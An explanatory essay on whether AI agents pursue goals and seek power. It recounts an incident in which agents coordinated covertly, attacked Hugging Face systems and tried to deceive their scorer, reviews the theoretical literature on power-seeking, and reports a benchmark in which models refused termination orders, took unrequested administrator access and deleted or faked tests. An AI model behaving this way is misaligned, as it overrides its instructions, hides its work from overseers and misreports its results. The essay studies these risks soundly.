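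The agents were supposed to work separately. On 8 July, some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

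*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. They didn't simply use it, because they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including falsifying the records. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the cheat would have earned full marks.

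The attack grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. According to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious.

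The agents' persistence went beyond single runs. One agent that had little computing budget left sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer coordinated work by hundreds of other agents and wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Most of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The investigators never saw the agents develop a general way to deceive the scorer.

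### Accident or pursuit of a goal

The incident resembles an industrial accident in some ways. Faulty tasks, a gap in the separation between agents and a false belief about the scorer all contributed, and nobody planned any of them. The agents also wasted much effort, sometimes conflicted with one another, and did not notice that the solution they already had would have worked.

But their behaviour did serve a consistent purpose. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same outcome, a passing score, and tried new methods when old ones failed. The main coordinator focused on Hugging Face's systems because they might be connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to stop focusing on them when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget. Dropping an action once it no longer serves an outcome is the sign Dickinson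 used to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in rats.

The aim "get the scorer to record a pass" also predicts the agents' behaviour much better than "do what the instructions ask". One would expect this kind of aim if reinforcement learning had rewarded passing scores regardless of how a model obtained them. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, similarly suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that.

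Nobody has yet shown that training caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists it among the questions METR wants independent researchers to answer. The behaviour probably wasn't a one-off, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

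Some agents ran experiments that risked their own attempts. This is harder to explain by a desire for reward, because an agent that cared only about its own score should not sacrifice it for others. However, many of these volunteers believed that seeing the flag had already disqualified them, and the agents that recruited them used this as an argument. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

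The number of participants can mislead in both directions. Seven hundred is a small share of tens of thousands, so the attack could register as mostly random variation on a measure like error-incoherence, which compares separate attempts, even though the participants all went wrong in the same way. But the 700 were not independent cases, because they read one another's messages and were mostly copies of one model. A few influential agents may have set the direction for the rest.

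The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described the agents' reasoning too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed.

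The incident was therefore partly an accident, but it was more the pursuit of a goal the agents had been trained for. People's mistakes created the conditions, and the agents then persistently pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out. This is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than a long time horizon, because the agents chose their own sub-goals and kept to them against the wishes of the people in charge. The investigators traced the attack to the agents' efforts to pass the test OpenAI had given them, so the incident is not evidence of a goal unrelated to their task.

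## Whether goal-directed AI would seek power

Suppose that an AI system does have a goal and pursues it competently. Three further claims lie between this and the conclusion that it will harm people:

1. Power would help it to achieve its goal, as it would help with most goals.
2. The system would therefore try to get power.
3. It would go far enough to do people serious harm.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these claims separately because each is harder to establish than the last. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence treats usefulness as "implying" pursuit, but this inference is doubtful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Pursuing something also doesn't imply doing harm to get it.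 Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

### Two doors

A small example shows why power might help with most goals. An agent has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. The first door leads to outcome A. The second leads to a choice between B, C and D. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the second door is better in three cases out of four.

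The advantage comes from being able to choose later. If the second door led to B, C or D at random, the agent would compare A with the average of the other three. With a symmetric distribution of values, it would be equally likely to prefer either door.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state on average:

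POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A room from which it can go to any one of three states and stay there has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

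The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value lands on A in 6 of these and behind the second door in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves, so it is like the door with one outcome behind it, and most reward functions favour avoiding it.

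The result depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.
- The agent's reward depends only on the states it visits.
- The agent acts optimally.
- It can't reach the options behind one door by going through another.
- "Most" goals means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each rearrangement counted equally.

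The second door's advantage also depends on the agent giving weight to later rewards. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the state directly behind each door, so the second door loses its advantage if the rewards for those two states come from the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that training produces. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

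### What agents with random desires would do

Gallow assumed that a superintelligent agent would have desires, treated those desires as random, and asked which choices they would make rational. His model assigns a separate random value to each complete way the world could turn out, including what the agent does as well as what it ends up with. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi may therefore dislike stopping to gather more computers, even if they would let it calculate more digits later.

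If the agent's desires are random and it chooses once between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow found three tendencies when the agent has three or more actions to choose from, or will make further choices later.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more predictable outcomes. Suppose it has three options, two with certain outcomes and one a lottery with equal chances of four other outcomes. The lottery's value is the average of four values, so it tends to be less extreme and is less often the best or worst option. If the values follow a normal distribution, the lottery is best about 28% of the time and each certain outcome about 36%. This bias is weak, and it may not favour the behaviour that Bostrom described. For instance, an agent that improves its own mind may find its later choices harder to predict.

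The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two futures, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of these three futures are independent and random, keeping its desires is best in two cases out of three.

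The third tendency is towards choices that allow more choices later, as with the two doors. Gallow showed that this differs from a tendency to stay alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play.

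Even where these tendencies exist, an option can be more likely than each of the alternatives and still be unlikely. If an agent has a thousand options and one of them is three times as probable as each of the others, it chooses that one only 0.3% of the time. Gallow concludes that random desires provide at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. He isn't sure that his three tendencies would even make an agent more likely to harm people, since a future without humans might offer it fewer choices.

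### Which positions are more powerful

The best reply to Gallow is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he tries to preserve what is true in the idea. He compares positions by the lotteries (sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes) that an agent could bring about from them. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no function ruled out except those that value every outcome equally.

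| One position gives more power than another if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | It almost certainly chooses the more powerful position |
| It offers more lotteries after someone relabels the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position |
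| It extends the range in every direction after relabelling | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position |

The first door leads to one outcome and the second leads to three, so the second gives more power in the sense given in the table's third row. Swapping the labels A and B turns the outcome behind the first door into one of the three behind the second.

Survival fits the definition in the first row, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent can no longer act, whereas a surviving agent could choose to do nothing and could usually do other things as well. Free information also never reduces what an agent can bring about, because the agent can ignore it. The point about survival is compatible with Gallow's roulette example, because an agent rarely has to choose between life and death with everything else equal. It usually chooses between actions that differ in both their risks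 and their possible gains.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his simpler results are elementary but still have consequences. If a position extends an agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The result therefore predicts that the agent will give something up to gain power, not just take power when it has nothing to lose.

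But Tarsney also proved that no measure can rank every pair of positions by power and correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can eliminate an outcome | Expected utility if it can favour an outcome |
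|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to satisfy, with only one bad outcome, wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that is hard to satisfy, with only one good outcome, wants a better chance of reaching it. We can't predict which position a randomly chosen agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

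Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of controlling almost everything than that of one with many strong rivals. An agent may still not seek such power if its prospects are already good or if it would have to give up too much in the attempt.

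Power in this sense needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom will give way if another asks for different toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking it from the others. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does come at least partly at others' expense. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that even an AI seeking power over the long run might cooperate with people at first if it could credibly expect to operate away from Earth, because cooperation could be the faster way to build its abilities. This is speculative, but it illustrates how much the prediction depends on the options available.

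Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that random goals favour keeping options open, and both think that predicting an agent's behaviour usually requires knowing more about its goals and situation. Tarsney doesn't claim that AI systems will have anything close to random goals. An AI might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Without knowing anything about its goals, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than a liking for power, but developers could train an AI to have it.

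### How far an agent would go

An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares addresses harm more directly. They divided a universe into regions and gave an agent a separate utility for what happens in each. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can use them to do better elsewhere. Caring a little doesn't prevent this. If nothing that happens in the region where humans live can lower the agent's utility by more than 5 units, it will still take their resources when doing so gains it more than 5 units elsewhere.

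Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that designers can choose how much the agent cares about each region. If they weight the human region heavily enough, the same mathematics implies that the agent will move resources into it. This is correct, but moving resources in isn't enough to protect people. The agent also has to want the right things to happen there, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought human preferences were too complicated for this to be likely. Thorstad answers that their theorems don't establish this. They therefore disagree about how well developers can train an AI to care about what people care about.

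Thorstad also objects that the superintelligent agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but don't understand why they shouldn't, which he calls the wise fool problem. Language models can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would lack this ability. But a system could understand a moral reason without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that AI systems will lack the motivation to act on moral reasons, but says that they would have to make that argument.

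His later paper considers the usual argument for expecting AI to have bad motives: developers may reward the wrong thing, or a goal learned in training may carry over badly to new situations. He agrees that both happen, but argues that misalignment need not be dangerous. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless, whereas the argument for danger requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

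A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and went ahead anyway. This is a reason to doubt that moral understanding is enough to prevent harmful actions, but it doesn't show that those agents would have sought power on the scale the danger argument requires.

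### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to inferring anything about shutdown from the number of options. To the two-door example, Thorstad adds a third door that leads to Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave. Inside, the agent can choose between 96 harmless activities, such as 96 ways of counting sheep. There are now 100 outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in 96% of cases. If the theorem described real agents, developers could keep them harmless simply by adding a Dreamland with enough activities.

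Someone might reply that an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep as much the same. Dreamland would then count as one outcome, and the second door would be best in three cases out of five. The prediction therefore depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, much as the share of optimisers depended on how one weighted the possible systems. If the theorem's defenders can treat 96 similar states as one, Thorstad can ask why they treat shutdown as just another state with a randomly drawn value.

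The theorem can't settle this without an assumption about what the agent wants. A better defence is to consider an agent with a job to do instead of one with random goals. An agent asked to repair a program, run a factory or prove a conjecture will fail if it spends its time on something unrelated, and it will usually fail if someone shuts it down halfway through. This suggests that many of the goals people would give a machine would also give it an incentive to avoid interruption. This argument is different from the theorem's, and it doesn't establish whether the agent also has a goal that rules out resisting interruption.

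Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values so that it behaves badly doesn't show how likely it is to behave badly. He values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. The same objection defeats arguments that only count the goals that fit a network's training data. In both cases, training might still favour some bad goals for other reasons.

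### Whether dangerous plans are enough

In 2023, Rob Bensinger tried to avoid assumptions about an AI's goals by arguing that the danger lies in the plans themselves. He considers a plan picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological aim, such as running a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody hostile to humanity wrote it. Plans powerful enough to achieve such aims would tend to involve gathering resources and removing obstacles.

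If this is right, the danger would extend to a tool that only writes plans for people to carry out. The argument also applies if the tool has no lasting goal.

Alexander Turner objects that Bensinger's argument concerns something other than instrumental convergence. Turner's theorem about optimal policies compares the actions that different goals favour, whereas Bensinger compares the plans that would achieve a single goal. To predict which plan an AI will produce, one still has to know how it selects plans. A trained AI may select them quite differently from a random choice that favours short plans.

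Suppose 1,000 plans would work and 990 of them are harmful. A system that picks one at random will choose a harmful plan 99% of the time, while a system that discards harmful plans first will never choose one. How much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success depends on the AI's environment. If the best harmful plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance, the difference is 15 percentage points. Whether the AI accepts that lower chance depends on how it chooses between plans.

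Turner's objection seems right, but it leaves Bensinger with a weaker argument that is still worrying. If developers reward success and pay little attention to how a system achieves it, training may favour a planner that won't give up those 15 points. Such a planner will choose harmful plans more often if they make up a larger share of the successful ones. Turner accepts that someone could validly make this kind of conjecture. If a task had no safe solution, attempting it would be dangerous for any planner. Nobody has measured what share of the plans for any very ambitious task would be harmful, so Bensinger's "very probably" is a judgement.

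### A test with system administrators

The mathematical arguments concern what ideal agents would do. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested how often real models seek power without being asked. They had seven models administer a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks, such as setting up remote access or finding the process that used the most processor time, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers designed the tasks so that extra power would be useful but not necessary.

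Azarm and colleagues counted behaviour as power-seeking if a model tried to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task required. A model asked to create a read-only account, for example, would be seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator access.

The model's instructions included either a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts, both warnings, or neither. Each model did ten runs in each of these four conditions, and the models attempted 2,800 tasks in total.

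Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read the records and flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, which left 40, or 1.4% of the total. The table gives each model's corrected rate and its average scores for two kinds of behaviour that the researchers recorded separately.

| Model | Power-seeking | Gaming the tests | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
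| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

The warning about termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. Before the human corrections, the rate was 2.0% with no warnings, 1.0% with the termination warning alone, and 2.1% in each of the other two conditions. But the warning did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was below 70%, with the openly stated aim of getting above the threshold.

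Models showed power-seeking much more often on longer tasks, in 8.7% of those that took them 16 to 20 turns compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro may account for part of this difference. It could see the names of the coming tasks, and after finishing one it would guess what the next involved and start work without instructions. This was its worst behaviour, but it looks more like confusion than power-seeking, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of it to hallucination. They didn't separate such cases from deliberate power-seeking, so the rate for the Gemini models is probably too high.

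The table's last column matters more for the danger argument than the low headline rate. In some runs, the researchers sent the model an emergency message telling it to abandon its task. The message included a security code from the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the time, usually on the grounds that an attacker had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed.

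These refusals fit the researchers' definition of power-seeking, which includes resisting termination, but the rates in the table's first column don't include them. Leaving them out is arguably reasonable, because a good administrator should be suspicious of strange orders, and this one reached Claude as an ordinary user's message. The researchers couldn't send a system message mid-conversation. But a person with a real emergency would have faced the same refusal, so an AI can be hard to stop even if it doesn't value its own survival.

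The benchmark has other limits:

- The researchers reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, found no mistakes, and assumed that there were none in the rest. If the judge had missed power-seeking in just 1% of them, the overall rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.4%.
- One of the seven tested models also served as the judge.
- Every run used the same tasks in the same order.
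- The researchers told the judge not to flag some unnecessary uses of administrator privileges if they were standard practice.
- Ten short tasks may not give an agent enough time to benefit from gaining power.

The judge flagged all 40 runs of a check in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so it can detect obvious cases. The results are good evidence that these models seldom sought extra power during short administrative jobs. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks or the more capable models released since.

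### The argument with weaker optimisers

Much of this reasoning assumes an agent that optimises well and keeps the same goal. If AI systems fall short of that, the argument that they are dangerous changes in a way that depends on how they fall short.

If optimisers are rare among all possible systems, that does not affect the link between goals and power, because the two-door argument applies to any agent that has a goal and can choose. Rarity is evidence only against the claim that a goal-directed system is likely to appear by accident.

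Partial optimisation weakens the tendency without removing it. If an agent picks the better door 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the chance that it chooses the door with three outcomes falls from 75% to 70%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the result from optimal to nearly optimal agents. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that always gets within 0.1 of the best possible result can still expect at least 0.65 behind the second door, compared with 0.5 behind the first. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, later work also covers a broader class of decision-makers and, under simplifying assumptions, trained agents.

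An agent with a short-lived goal has less reason to seek power, because power takes time to acquire. Suppose an agent has to process as many files as it can, at one per minute. It could stop for 20 minutes to gain access to a second computer, then work twice as fast. It would process more files this way only if the job lasted more than 40 minutes. An agent whose goal ends with a short task has little reason to gather resources and no reason to survive beyond the task. But the incentive returns as people give AI systems longer tasks, and even a goal that lasts an hour can give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped within that hour.

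If AI systems pursue goals only where training has taught them to, we should not expect a capable system to maximise an arbitrary fixed goal by default. The theorems about random goals would also lose most of their relevance, since the systems' goals would come from training and instructions. This would defeat one version of the argument that AI is dangerous, which holds that intelligence alone leads to a single lasting goal and that this goal leads to a struggle for power with humanity.

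A badly chosen training goal can still do harm. In the SysAdmin tests, GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server, then deleted the script that would have tested it. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. Neither model had to invent a goal to do this. Passing the tests was close to what people had asked for, but once the work became hard, a model could pursue that goal without doing the work. If a system had more ability and wider access, the same kind of mistake could lead it to deceive its supervisors or take resources it shouldn't have. It would then be seeking power to serve a goal people had trained into it, and this could happen even if its goal changed the next day.

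An agent can also cause harm without a consistent goal. Azarm and colleagues saw models enable remote login for the most powerful account on the machine and give restricted users full access, sometimes after abandoning their assigned tasks. A confused agent can leave a system as open to attackers as a scheming one can. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 commands and its copies together issue ten million commands a day, they will make about 100 such mistakes daily. These mistakes won't form a plan, and the agent won't resist correction, so they are easier to deal with than a capable opponent. But some may be irreversible, and a more capable agent with access to more important systems can do more damage with each one.
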